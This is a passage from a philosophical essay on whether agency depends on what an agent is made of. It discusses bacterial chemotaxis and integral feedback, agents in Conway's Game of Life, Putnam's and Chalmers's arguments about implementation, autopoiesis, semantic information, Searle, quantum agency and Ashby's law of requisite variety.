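| 0.4 times | 22 minutes | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 times | 9 minutes | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 times | 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 times | 1 minute | 0.65 | 0.98 |

In every measurement with some CheR present, precision stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, while the adaptation time changed by a factor of 22. Cells with no CheR did not tumble, as the formula for A* predicts when V_R is zero. The chapter describes the range of CheR levels as about two orders of magnitude, but the data points it reproduces cover only a factor of about 15, from 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal level. Even that range is far wider than a finely tuned mechanism could tolerate.

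In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) made the link with engineering explicit by showing that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning must use some form of integral control. If they are right, the heater and the cell resemble each other because anything that solves this problem has to solve it in roughly this way.

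Adaptation in real cells is not quite perfect. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that it becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises. A physical store has limits that the equation leaves out. A receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, and once these are full the cell can't add more, just as a heater at full power can't warm the room any further.

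### What the bacterium holds constant

The loop holds receptor activity constant, and through it the tumbling rate, but not the cell's food intake or the concentration of food around it. A bacterium in water with no nutrients would eventually starve even though it adapted perfectly.

This makes the comparison with the heater less close than the equations suggest. The heater's owner wants the room to be at 20 °C, so the controller works well when the error is zero, whereas the bacterium benefits from a nonzero error. Integral feedback removes the error from a constant disturbance, but a steadily growing disturbance leaves a constant error. If the outdoor temperature fell by one degree every hour, the third heater controller would have to keep raising its store, and the room would stay about a sixth of a degree too cold. Likewise, while a bacterium swims up a gradient, the attractant keeps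 increasing and the activity stays below its set point, so the cell tumbles less and keeps going. The feedback lets the cell ignore the background level and respond to changes in it.

In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) argue that feedback guarantees that the activity returns to its resting level when the input is constant. But feedback does not by itself determine how well the cell navigates, which also depends on factors such as the speed of adaptation.

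The heater and the bacterium share a control mechanism, but it is most of what the heater controller does and only one part of the bacterium's system for finding food. The case is strong evidence that *parts* of agents can be the same in different materials. It also shows that studying those parts abstractly can be worthwhile, since the mathematics correctly predicted which properties of the bacterium would vary and which would not. To show that two whole agents are the same, one would also have to compare the larger loop, including what the steering is for.

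### A world with no chemistry

An agent in Conway's Game of Life would be a more extreme example of agency in a different substrate. Life is a grid of square cells, each on or off, which change in steps. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three neighbours are on. This world has no molecules or temperature, yet people have built logic gates from patterns of cells, and whole computers from those gates.

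*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) asks whether a small pattern could determine what a large grid becomes. The grid has 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. Someone may arrange the cells in one corner, 10²⁰ by 10²⁰, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. They can't see the rest, which starts out random. Could they choose an arrangement that makes the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps? Readers pointed out that the random region might contain a rival pattern that would produce a different picture, so Flint weakened the question to require success in nearly all random surroundings.

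A pattern in the Game of Life that steered outcomes toward a goal would be good evidence for substrate independence, because it would do so without chemistry. It would also be a problem for accounts that require an agent to supply the energy for its actions, such as that of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Life has no equivalent of conserved energy, and small patterns called gliders can travel across the grid forever without fuel.

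But nobody has answered the question. Life can carry out any computation, but that is far from showing that an agent could survive in random surroundings. Most machines in Life stop working if a single cell changes. A pattern that spread across the grid would have to clear away debris and withstand collisions. A large machine can move only by rebuilding itself in a new place. By late 2021, enthusiasts had made progress on patterns that clear debris, but had not fully proved that the patterns work.

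Flint hypothesised that any pattern with this much influence must perceive, think and act in ways recognisably like an AI. Several commenters doubted this because, if the rules are known and the debris is statistically the same everywhere, a designer could work out one strategy and build it into the starting pattern, which would then need no intelligence of its own. One commenter suggested that a fairer test of AI would require the pattern to learn the rules or discover regularities in its surroundings. *Discovering Agents* draws a similar distinction between inherited and independent agency.

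Flint also thinks that whether a world permits such patterns is a deep fact about its physics. If so, substrate independence has to be the conditional claim that where a substrate supports the right relations, nothing else about it matters for agency. It can't mean that agents are possible in every substrate, because many simple rules for a grid would make every pattern die out or freeze, however it was organised.

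### Is it really the same organisation?

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the standard examples of multiple realisation often describe the mind coarsely and the brain finely. A person and an octopus both count as hungry, even though they look for different food in different ways, but any difference between their brains counts as a different physical state. Describing the mind and the brain at the same level of detail might give one kind of hunger and one kind of brain state, or two of each.

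In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro add the condition that two things realise the same kind in different ways only if the differences between them affect how they do the job. Shapiro's example is a corkscrew. A single-lever corkscrew and one with two wings meet this condition because they pull out the cork in different ways, but steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design don't, because both metals just supply the stiffness.

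By this standard, two thermostats with strips of slightly different alloys are two copies of one mechanism. The heater controller and the bacterium count as different mechanisms because they accumulate an error in different ways. The controller's chip adds up numbers, whereas the cell relies on one enzyme that is always working and another that acts only on active receptors.

The objection about detail is harder to answer. Described as integral feedback, the heater and the cell both have a store that changes until the error is gone. In more detail, they differ, because the heater's multiplier is constant and the cell's isn't, and because the Barkai–Leibler model responds differently to adding attractant and to removing it. In less detail, both respond to their surroundings, but so does a thermometer. Anyone who claims that two systems have the same agency therefore has to state the level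 of detail and use it for both. Integral feedback is a reasonable choice of level because systems that have it can return exactly to a set point, which most systems can't do.

*Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares models of *E. coli* and another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. According to the paper, both adapt robustly, but *B. subtilis* has two additional feedback loops. The model predicts that these keep its resting signal steady when the amounts of CheR and CheB change, which *E. coli* cannot do. Both species use proteins and methyl groups, so their materials are much the same, but their organisation differs. If agency depended mainly on material, the two bacteria should be more alike as controllers than *E. coli* and a heater. Yet all three adapt exactly, and in keeping its set point steady, *B. subtilis* is more like a controller that stores its set point in memory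 than like *E. coli*.

### Does a rock have the same organisation?

Putnam later turned against functionalism. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, meaning every system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If that were true, any ordinary object would have the right organisation for agency, and functionalism would have to count a rock as an agent as much as anything else.

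A heater that switches between on and off every minute from 12:00 to 12:07 illustrates his argument. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. So it passes through one group of states in the first minute, a different group in the second, and so on up to the seventh. If we call the groups from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "on" and the other three "off", the rock has gone through on, off, on, off, on, off, on, just as the heater did.

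Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this matches only what actually happened. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* go from any given state to the right next state, however it had got there. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. The automaton may also have states that didn't come up during those seven minutes, and the labels don't specify what the rock would do in them.

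Chalmers then strengthened the argument he was attacking. Suppose an object contains a clock that reliably goes through a long series of states and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. One can label the combinations of clock and dial states so that the object meets his conditions for implementing any automaton without inputs. He concluded that such automata are too simple to be interesting, because each state has only one possible successor. A thermostat's next state also depends on the temperature, whereas a clock goes through the same states whatever the temperature.

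False implementations are possible even for automata with inputs. If an object also keeps a complete record of its inputs, one can label its records so that it implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers's example is a machine that always outputs zero. With a dial and a record, it would count as implementing another machine that tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero anyway. He therefore required the states to have separate parts, each in its own region of the object and each changing in the right way for every combination of the others. False implementations are still possible in principle, but the object would have to grow very quickly. With three parts, it would have to triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

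He left two problems open. These gigantic false implementations still satisfy his definition, though it seems they shouldn't. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer can move the same piece of data around its memory.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, any open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states the automaton goes through on one run. This has some force as an objection about consciousness. Chalmers mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. It is hard to believe that blocking a brain connection that isn't in use could by itself change what the person is feeling.

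The objection is much weaker for agency. Whether a thermostat steers the room toward 20 °C depends on what it would do if the room got colder or warmer. A film of a thermostat shows the same sequence of states, but it doesn't steer the temperature because it wouldn't respond to a change in the room. The rock in Putnam's argument likewise matches a sequence of states without steering anything.

### A thermostat on a website

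A system can also satisfy Chalmers's conditions and still fail to steer. Suppose a website carries out a thermostat's computation. A visitor types in the temperature, the set point and whether the heater is on, and the page displays "on" or "off" according to the thermostat's table. It would have given the right answer for any other temperature too. But the page isn't connected to a heater, so it has no more effect on the room than the thermostat with the cut wire.

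The computation alone is therefore not enough for agency. If a householder checks the page every ten minutes and adjusts the heater accordingly, the room will stay near 20 °C, but the feedback loop now runs through the householder, who may get bored and stop. If an engineer connects the website to a sensor in the room and to the heater, it will regulate the room's temperature from another continent. The program and the computer it runs on can be the same in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the program's output affects the temperature it receives next.

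The unconnected website refutes the simple claim that anything running the right program is an agent. It does not refute the argument for substrate independence, because that argument's first premise was about causal relations among sensing, goal and action, and the website lacks some of them. The example also limits which materials can be substituted. A thermostat's comparator can be metal, silicon or a person with a pencil, but the part that acts on the room has to be able to heat air. A Game of Life pattern could be organised exactly like a thermostat and control some quantity in its own grid, but it would not warm a room unless someone connected the grid to a heater.

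## The case that agency depends on what the agent is made of

Few of the people who think that agency depends on its substrate believe that carbon is special. Most of them think it depends on something that living cells have and household devices lack, but they disagree about what that is. Their claims exclude different systems:

| Agency depends on | A system this would exclude |
|---|---|
| a particular material, such as protein | a cell with the same organisation but built from other molecules |
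| self-maintaining organisation | an ordinary thermostat, even one made of protein |
| fine physical detail | a robot that behaves like an animal but has none of its chemistry |
| physical laws or conditions | a quantum system completely isolated from its surroundings |

Substrate independence is false if agency requires a particular material, but it can still be true if agency requires self-maintenance, because self-maintenance is a kind of organisation. Defenders of the self-maintenance requirement often conclude, though, that only living things are agents.

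### Goals of one's own

The argument from self-maintenance takes up the question of whose goal a thermostat pursues:

1. An agent's goals must be its own.
2. A system's goals are its own only if its existence depends on meeting them.
3. A thermostat goes on existing whether or not the room reaches 20 °C.
4. So a thermostat is not an agent.

The biology behind this argument comes largely from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the materials for the membrane that keeps them together.

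Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, describe the same circle in terms of constraints. An enzyme is a constraint because it changes the speed of a reaction without being used up. In an organism, each component process depends on at least one other and helps produce at least one other. A thermostat's metal strip is also a constraint, since it determines when current reaches the heater. But neither the heater nor the warm room makes metal strips, and if the contact corrodes, the loop can't replace it. Jaeger and colleagues exclude candle flames and hurricanes for a similar reason. Both keep their form for a while by using energy from their surroundings, but neither makes its own parts.

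Self-production alone doesn't obviously supply goals. Maturana and Varela thought that it didn't, and that purposes belong only to an observer's description of a living system. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a system also needs *adaptivity*, meaning that it detects when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. Without adaptivity, a system is alive until it dies, but nothing it does distinguishes a bad situation from a worse one. In the same year, Alvaro Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria tied action more closely to self-production, arguing that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are two aspects of one organisation. For example, a bacterium's metabolism builds the motors that take it to the food its metabolism needs.

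The second premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose a thermostat controls the heater in an unattended polar hut, and its own battery fails permanently below −30 °C. The thermostat now has to keep the hut warm to keep working, so it meets the condition, but nobody would say that moving it from a living room to the hut made it an agent. If the last visitor had set the dial to −40 °C, the thermostat would have let the hut cool past −30 °C, and its battery would have failed. Staying above −30 °C is in some sense good for the thermostat, but that benefit plays no part in determining its set point.

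A definition of agency can exclude the thermostat in the hut by also requiring an agent to produce and repair its own parts. This requirement needs a justification, because a system could depend on its own success without manufacturing anything. Jaeger and colleagues answer that the standard of success must arise from the system's organisation, and that a system that can't perish has no reason to act. This explains why starvation is bad for an amoeba without appealing to anyone's wishes. It is less clear that steering toward a goal requires the goal to arise this way.

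Self-sacrifice is a different problem for the view that a goal is an agent's own only when the agent's existence depends on meeting it. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, before it can multiply, which protects their neighbours. In these cases the goal seems to be the agent's own, even though meeting it ends the agent's existence. Yet the view implies that defending the hive is not the bee's goal.

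One reply is that the colony is the self-maintaining system and the bee is one of its parts. This works fairly well for bees but badly for a person who dies rescuing a stranger. A better reply weakens the premise. An agent must still maintain itself to have goals of its own, but not every goal has to serve that maintenance. The bee and the rescuer then both count as agents, and the thermostat still doesn't. However, self-maintenance no longer explains why a particular goal belongs to the agent. The rescuer's goal may have come from parents or a religion, and the objection to the thermostat's set point was that it came from outside.

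Biologists can also attribute goals by looking at evolutionary history. On this view, a frog's response to small black spots is about flies because catching flies helped its ancestors reproduce. The same approach could explain the bee's sting, which protects relatives that share her genes. It would give no basis for attributing goals to a newly made artificial cell, however well the cell maintained itself, because the cell has no ancestors.

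None of this makes agency depend on a particular material. Maturana and Varela, who counted living systems as machines, held that many different kinds of components can realise a machine's organisation. Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish an organism's organisation from its physical structure, which has to keep changing for the organisation to persist. They think only organisms have this organisation, but that is a claim about what exists now. If engineers built a machine that made all its own parts and needed to act to keep doing so, the argument from self-maintenance would give no reason to deny that it was an agent just because it contained silicon.

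Self-maintenance still limits what a system can be made of, though it doesn't require one particular material. The parts have to form from materials the system can obtain, and enough energy has to flow through it to replace what breaks down. A large diamond, for example, can't repair itself by metabolism, and it hardly needs to at ordinary temperatures.

### What a system needs to know to survive

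If an agent's own goal is to keep existing, we can ask how much of its information about the world serves that goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a way to measure this. They start with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They then break the correlation between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system survives less well.

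One of their examples is a bird that has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. Swapping many such birds between forests would leave their memories intact, but the memories would no longer match where the food is. More of the swapped birds would die over the following year, because they need to know where to find food. Swapping rocks between fields wouldn't make them crumble any faster, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would be in about the same condition an hour later, because neither needs information that the move would destroy.

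To make this exact, let p(x, y) be the probability that the system starts in state x and its surroundings in state y. Complete scrambling replaces this with p(x)p(y), so that each is as varied as before but knowing one no longer helps to predict the other. The value of the information is the difference this makes to the system's *viability*, V, after a chosen time:

value of information = V(without scrambling) − V(with scrambling)

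Kolchinsky and Wolpert define V as minus the entropy of the system's state, where entropy is the uncertainty about that state in bits. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a body's atoms would make it alive, so a body that could be in almost any arrangement is very unlikely to be alive.

Some of the information may be useless, so they also scramble it partially, by merging states of the surroundings that the system could tell apart, and look for the least information that leaves viability unchanged. They call this minimum the amount of *semantic information*. In their model, food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, moves toward it one place at a time, and can eat when it is within one place of it. Knowing which of the five places has the food takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach the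 middle three places without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the agent needs only 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to whether it survives.

After five steps, scrambling all the information has lowered this agent's viability by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for every bit of information it had. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest grading a system's autonomous agency by how much semantic information it has, though they leave open which of their measures is best for this.

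The same procedure can be applied to thermometers. Suppose we keep half of a large batch in rooms at 10 °C and half in rooms at 30 °C until each thermometer shows the temperature of its room. Each reading now gives one bit of information about the room. If we then reassign the thermometers to the rooms at random, half of them will start with a reading that doesn't match their new room. A year later, no more of them will have broken than if they had stayed where they were. If viability is the probability of still being intact, the bit has no value to the thermometer.

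The entropy measure gives a different result after half a minute. In that time, the gap between the thermometer's reading and the room temperature in the earlier example shrinks by 63%. Thermometers moved from cold rooms to warm ones read about 23 °C, those moved the other way read about 17 °C, and the rest still read 10 °C or 30 °C. Scrambling therefore produces four equally likely readings instead of two. If we describe each thermometer only by its reading, scrambling has raised its entropy from one bit to two, so the information had a value of one bit. Ten minutes later, the readings are back at 10 °C and 30 °C, and the value is zero.

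It would be silly to conclude that a thermometer is an agent for half a minute, because entropy is only a proxy for existence here, and the thermometers exist just as much at 17 °C as at 10 °C. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss the drawbacks of this choice, including that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, and mention the probability of staying within a set of viable states as an alternative. That works better for thermometers, but somebody has to specify which states are viable. For a cell, the viable states are hard to identify but not very arbitrary, since outside them the cell stops producing itself, whereas for a thermometer they depend on what people would still call a thermometer.

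The thermostat in the polar hut does better on this test than one in a living room. If we scrambled the information its sensor picks up, the hut would often get too cold and the battery would fail. The thermostat therefore uses some semantic information. It makes none of its own parts, but the measure tests only whether survival depends on information.

If scrambling prevented the bee from noticing a bear, she would be more likely to live, so her information about the bear has negative value. She is right about the bear, and stinging it is what worker bees do, yet Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative value as a kind of error, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The *amount* of semantic information avoids this problem because it includes bits that either raise or lower viability. By that measure, both the bee and the mutant have semantic information, though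 we can't tell from it that the bee is defending anything.

### Simulated storms and real heaters

John Searle's claim that a mind needs causal powers equivalent to a brain's rests on a difference between simulating a process and producing it. A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated fire burns nothing down. Searle asked why anyone should expect a simulation of thinking to be different. Applied to agency, the argument is:

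1. A program specifies only how to manipulate symbols.
2. Manipulating symbols that describe a process does not in general produce the process.
3. So running a program that describes an agent does not in itself produce an agent.

The conclusion is right, as the unconnected thermostat website showed, but it doesn't follow that the program can't be *part* of an agent. When the same program controls a real heater, the heater supplies the heat, so no simulated heat has to become real. The program supplies the comparison, and it can't simulate comparing 17 with 20 without actually comparing them.

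Searle had considered a similar reply about robots. He imagined himself inside one, following rules for manipulating symbols. Some of the symbols came from a camera, and others moved the robot's limbs. He would still understand none of them, so he concluded that adding a camera and motors adds no understanding. His conclusion may be correct, but it is about understanding rather than agency. If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, the robot can reach its goal even if the person inside doesn't know what the symbols mean. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis on embodiment, Miller (2025) requires agents to be able to sense and manipulate the external world, and argues that artificial components could give AI models these abilities.

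The argument works much better against simulated self-maintenance. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis on a grid. A catalyst joins pairs of particles into links, the links form a closed chain around the catalyst, and when a link decays, new ones can fill the gap. This illustrates the organisation of a cell, but the chain doesn't repair the computer or power it. Whether the chain maintains itself depends on whether a pattern in memory counts as something that can be maintained. Someone who requires real metabolism will say it doesn't, because simulating a physical process doesn't produce its physical effects.

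Searle allowed that something other than brain tissue might produce a mind, as in Martians with a different chemistry. He treated this as an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He required that the material have the causal powers that produce understanding. We know what the parts of a thermostat have to do, so we can check whether a new material would work. Nobody yet knows what a material has to do to produce understanding, so we can't yet use his requirement to decide which materials to rule out.

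### Life at the scale of molecules

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a reason to expect that few materials can support agency. Metabolism takes place in water, among molecules a few millionths of a millimetre across. At that scale, everything is in constant random motion, and a cell works by biasing this motion rather than by pushing rigid parts along fixed paths.

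Random molecular motion affects a cell's molecular machines far more than it affects a thermostat. At room temperature, the typical energy of this motion is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Splitting ATP, the reaction that powers many of these machines, releases only about 20 times as much, so random motion affects every step. Moving a thermostat's contact by one millimetre against a force of a tenth of a newton takes 10⁻⁴ joules, about 25 million billion times the energy of the random motion, so an engineer can ignore that motion when designing the contact.

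If the organisation that matters for agency is only "compare, then correct", many materials can share it. But if it includes how a cell's molecules move, collide and rebuild one another, perhaps only something very like a cell can have it. In that case, substrate independence would still be true, since anything with the same organisation would have the same agency, but it would have almost no applications outside biology.

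The argument needs a reason to think that agency depends on the fine detail, and the evidence suggests that steering alone does not. *E. coli* cells adapted almost as exactly as before when experimenters varied the level of one enzyme over a wide range, and integral feedback explained this without describing molecular collisions. A defender can reply that adaptation is one small mechanism and that self-production is far more demanding. Godfrey-Smith was also more concerned with how minds and subjective experience arise than with steering. This reply is fair, but it makes the case for fine detail depend on the case for self-maintenance.

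Much of the detail also comes from size and surroundings rather than from chemistry. Water molecules knock any swimmer as small as a bacterium off course, whether it is made of protein or gold. Someone designing a gold swimmer would have to deal with the same randomness that evolution did, and might arrive at a similar solution. That solution would depend on the swimmer's scale, so it could also work in a different material.

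### Can an algorithm decide what matters?

Jaeger and colleagues have a further argument, which would exclude every program however it was connected to the world. They define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols that encodes operations a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An organism's surroundings contain indefinitely many features that might matter to it, and nobody can specify them in advance as a well-defined set.
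2. Before an organism can solve a problem by applying rules, it has to pick out the features relevant to its goals.
3. An algorithm works only within a frame that something else has specified. Using a second algorithm to choose the frame requires another frame, and so on without end.
4. So no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant.
5. Agency depends on picking out what is relevant, so agency is not fundamentally computation.

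The word "completely" matters because Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can imitate and approximate what organisms do. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The comparison is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorems are about proofs rather than abilities such as finding food.

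Their own example of a bacterium creates a difficulty for the third premise. They describe its swimming toward sugar as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, and say that a bacterium can develop new internal models only through natural selection. But then the regress stops with evolution, which fixed which molecules the receptors respond to, so the cell never has to work out whether sugar is relevant. A thermostat's regress stops too, with a designer who decided that temperature was relevant. If stopping this way is good enough for the bacterium, then the fact that a program's regress stops this way can't by itself show that the program doesn't pick out what is relevant.

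A program can also change which inputs it uses, as when a learning program stops relying on a sensor whose readings have no predictive value. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a programmer still chose the sensors and the standard of success. But the bacterium didn't choose its receptors either. They could say that the bacterium's standard of success is its own because it maintains itself, but that is the earlier argument about goals and has nothing to do with computability.

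The first premise is also too weak to support the conclusion that Jaeger and colleagues draw. Nobody could have listed in advance all the interesting patterns found in Conway's Game of Life, yet a short algorithm generates them all. A defender can reply that the grid and its cells are specified beforehand, whereas the possibilities open to living things are not. But the laws of physics may likewise specify what molecules can do, with "food" and "danger" being descriptions of the results. Jaeger and colleagues say that their account needs no new laws of physics. They reject the claim that all physical processes are computable. Whether that claim is true is an open question, but they would have to explain where in a bacterium the known laws stop being computable.

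They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that in a living system, every process that makes something is itself the product of another process inside the system, and that no computable model can capture such a system completely. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that his central proof is mistaken, and Aloisius Louie defended it the following year. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's circular organisation in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate this organisation, but left open whether organisms have other properties that would prevent simulation.

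Mossio is a leading defender of the view that organisms have a special, self-maintaining organisation, so one can hold that view without thinking that life is uncomputable. If the argument from relevance succeeded, it would count against programs being agents, but not against agents made of unusual materials, since an artificial cell made from unfamiliar molecules would be no more an algorithm than an amoeba is.

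### Agents in a purely quantum world

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that physical law does restrict which systems can be agents. They require an agent to do three things:

- build a model of the world
- use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions
- reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility

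Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to work when the chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. Its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. A thermostat makes no such calculation, and Adlam and colleagues set thermostats aside because their interest is in deliberation, which is much more than the capacity to steer.

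The systems they rule out are *purely quantum*. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state |0⟩, state |1⟩, or a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. In everyday objects, interaction with the surroundings, called decoherence, singles out one set of alternatives, such as definite positions. A purely quantum system has no such preferred set, and nothing measures it.

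Such a system can't copy an unknown state. Suppose a device turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that they act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into:

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies would be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + βα|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are equal only if α or β is zero, that is, if there was no superposition. This is the no-cloning theorem.

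Adlam and colleagues argue that the quantum no-cloning theorem, which rules out perfectly copying an unknown state, blocks the first two conditions for agency, modelling the surroundings and comparing actions. To model its surroundings, an agent has to copy information from them. If it took a state out of the environment instead, the model would describe something that is no longer there. To compare two actions, the agent has to try each on its own copy of the model. Imperfect copying is possible, but quality falls as the number of copies rises. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method gives 5/6 for two copies and approaches 2/3 for many.

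They then suppose that the environment happens to contain as many identical copies as the agent could want. This meets the first two conditions, but the third still fails because of linearity. An operation that picks the right action when the comparison has a definite result will apply a mixture of both actions when the result is a superposition. In one of their examples, the agent wants a qubit in state |0⟩ and can either leave it alone or flip it. The qubit starts with a probability of 0.75 of being found in |0⟩, so leaving it alone is better. The deliberating circuit lowers that probability to 0.625.

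One could object that the third condition is strict, since a system that usually improves its situation might deserve some credit even if it never settles on one action. Across the four circuits that Adlam and colleagues tested, the average result was about 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a random state. They don't think this amounts to agency, because the circuit never chooses the single best action. A simpler quantum device could carry out one fixed calculation without copying anything. They say that a device that could always reset a qubit to |0⟩ would not be an agent in their sense, because it would have nothing to deliberate about. On a looser definition, such a device might be a quantum counterpart of the thermostat.

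They resolve this by appealing to decoherence. If the environment's states always belong to a known set of distinct alternatives, an agent can copy them perfectly, compare its options and choose the best. Brains, computers and thermostats all operate under these conditions. The restriction is therefore on physical conditions, not materials, and it does not distinguish silicon from living cells.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, look to physical indeterminacy for the opposite reason, to make room for goals. They object to accounts based on self-maintaining organisation because, if the constraints in an organism's body are enough to cause its behaviour, its goals play no part in causing it. They therefore propose that goal-directed behaviour must in principle be measurably different from other behaviour, and that the difference can't come from bodily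 processes that already have a sufficient explanation. They speculate that the difference appears as additional unpredictability in the body, which nudges the organism toward its goal.

Adlam and colleagues don't rule this out, since their result applies only where no measurement or collapse takes place. But the objection treats a goal as an extra cause that competes with the mechanism. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 17 °C has a measurable effect, and the mechanism explains every step of it. The set point still has an effect because it is part of the mechanism. Additional randomness would also need to favour the goal, since a thermostat whose contact sometimes closed at random would hold the room's temperature less steadily.

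## What can be said about agency without naming a substrate

The commenter who brought up the thermometer claimed that there is little to study about agency apart from its substrate. One way to test this claim is to look for results that hold for every controller, whatever it is made of, and see how much they explain. Integral feedback is one such result, but it concerns a single kind of mechanism. Cybernetics, information theory and machine learning have produced others that apply more widely.

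### Enough responses for the disturbances

One of the earliest principles of this kind, which apply whatever a system is made of, is the law of requisite variety, put forward by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can be in, often counted in bits. Suppose a room faces eight equally likely kinds of weather, which is 3 bits of variety, and its heater has four settings, which is 2 bits. Suppose also that at any one setting, different weather always gives a different room temperature. Each setting then produces the desired temperature in at most one kind of weather, so the heater can get it right in at most four of the eight. Even the best choice of settings leaves at least two different room temperatures, which is 1 bit of variety.

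Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering

Buffering is anything that absorbs disturbances without the controller having to respond, such as insulation. If thick walls reduced the kinds of weather that affect the room from eight to four, the heater's four settings could be enough.

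The on/off thermostat from the earlier heating example has only two actions at any moment, but it can keep the heater on for any length of time, and the room responds slowly enough to smooth out the switching. Its variety runs out when the outdoor temperature is below −10 °C and the heater never stops. It then responds in the same way to −15 °C and −20 °C, and the room ends up at about 15 °C when it is −15 °C outdoors and about 10 °C when it is −20 °C.

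Whether the thermostat has two responses or hundreds depends on how one counts. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) makes a similar point about disturbances, that Ashby's law depends heavily on how they are counted and applies to a real case only if that way of counting fits the case. In the example with eight kinds of weather, the result depended on the assumption that no two kinds give the same temperature at the same setting.

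People often quote a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it ignores buffering. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet copes with many different foods and poisons.

Having many responses helps only if they suit the disturbances. Someone who chose the heater's setting at random would have 2 bits of variety but no control over the room's temperature. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) restates the law in terms of entropy, so that control depends on the mutual information between response and disturbance. This is zero when the settings are chosen at random, however many there are.

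### What a thermometer is worth to a controller

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much sensing can help. Let X be the state of the thing to be controlled and C the reading on which the controller acts. Then:

uncertainty removed with sensing ≤ most that any action can remove without sensing + I(X; C)

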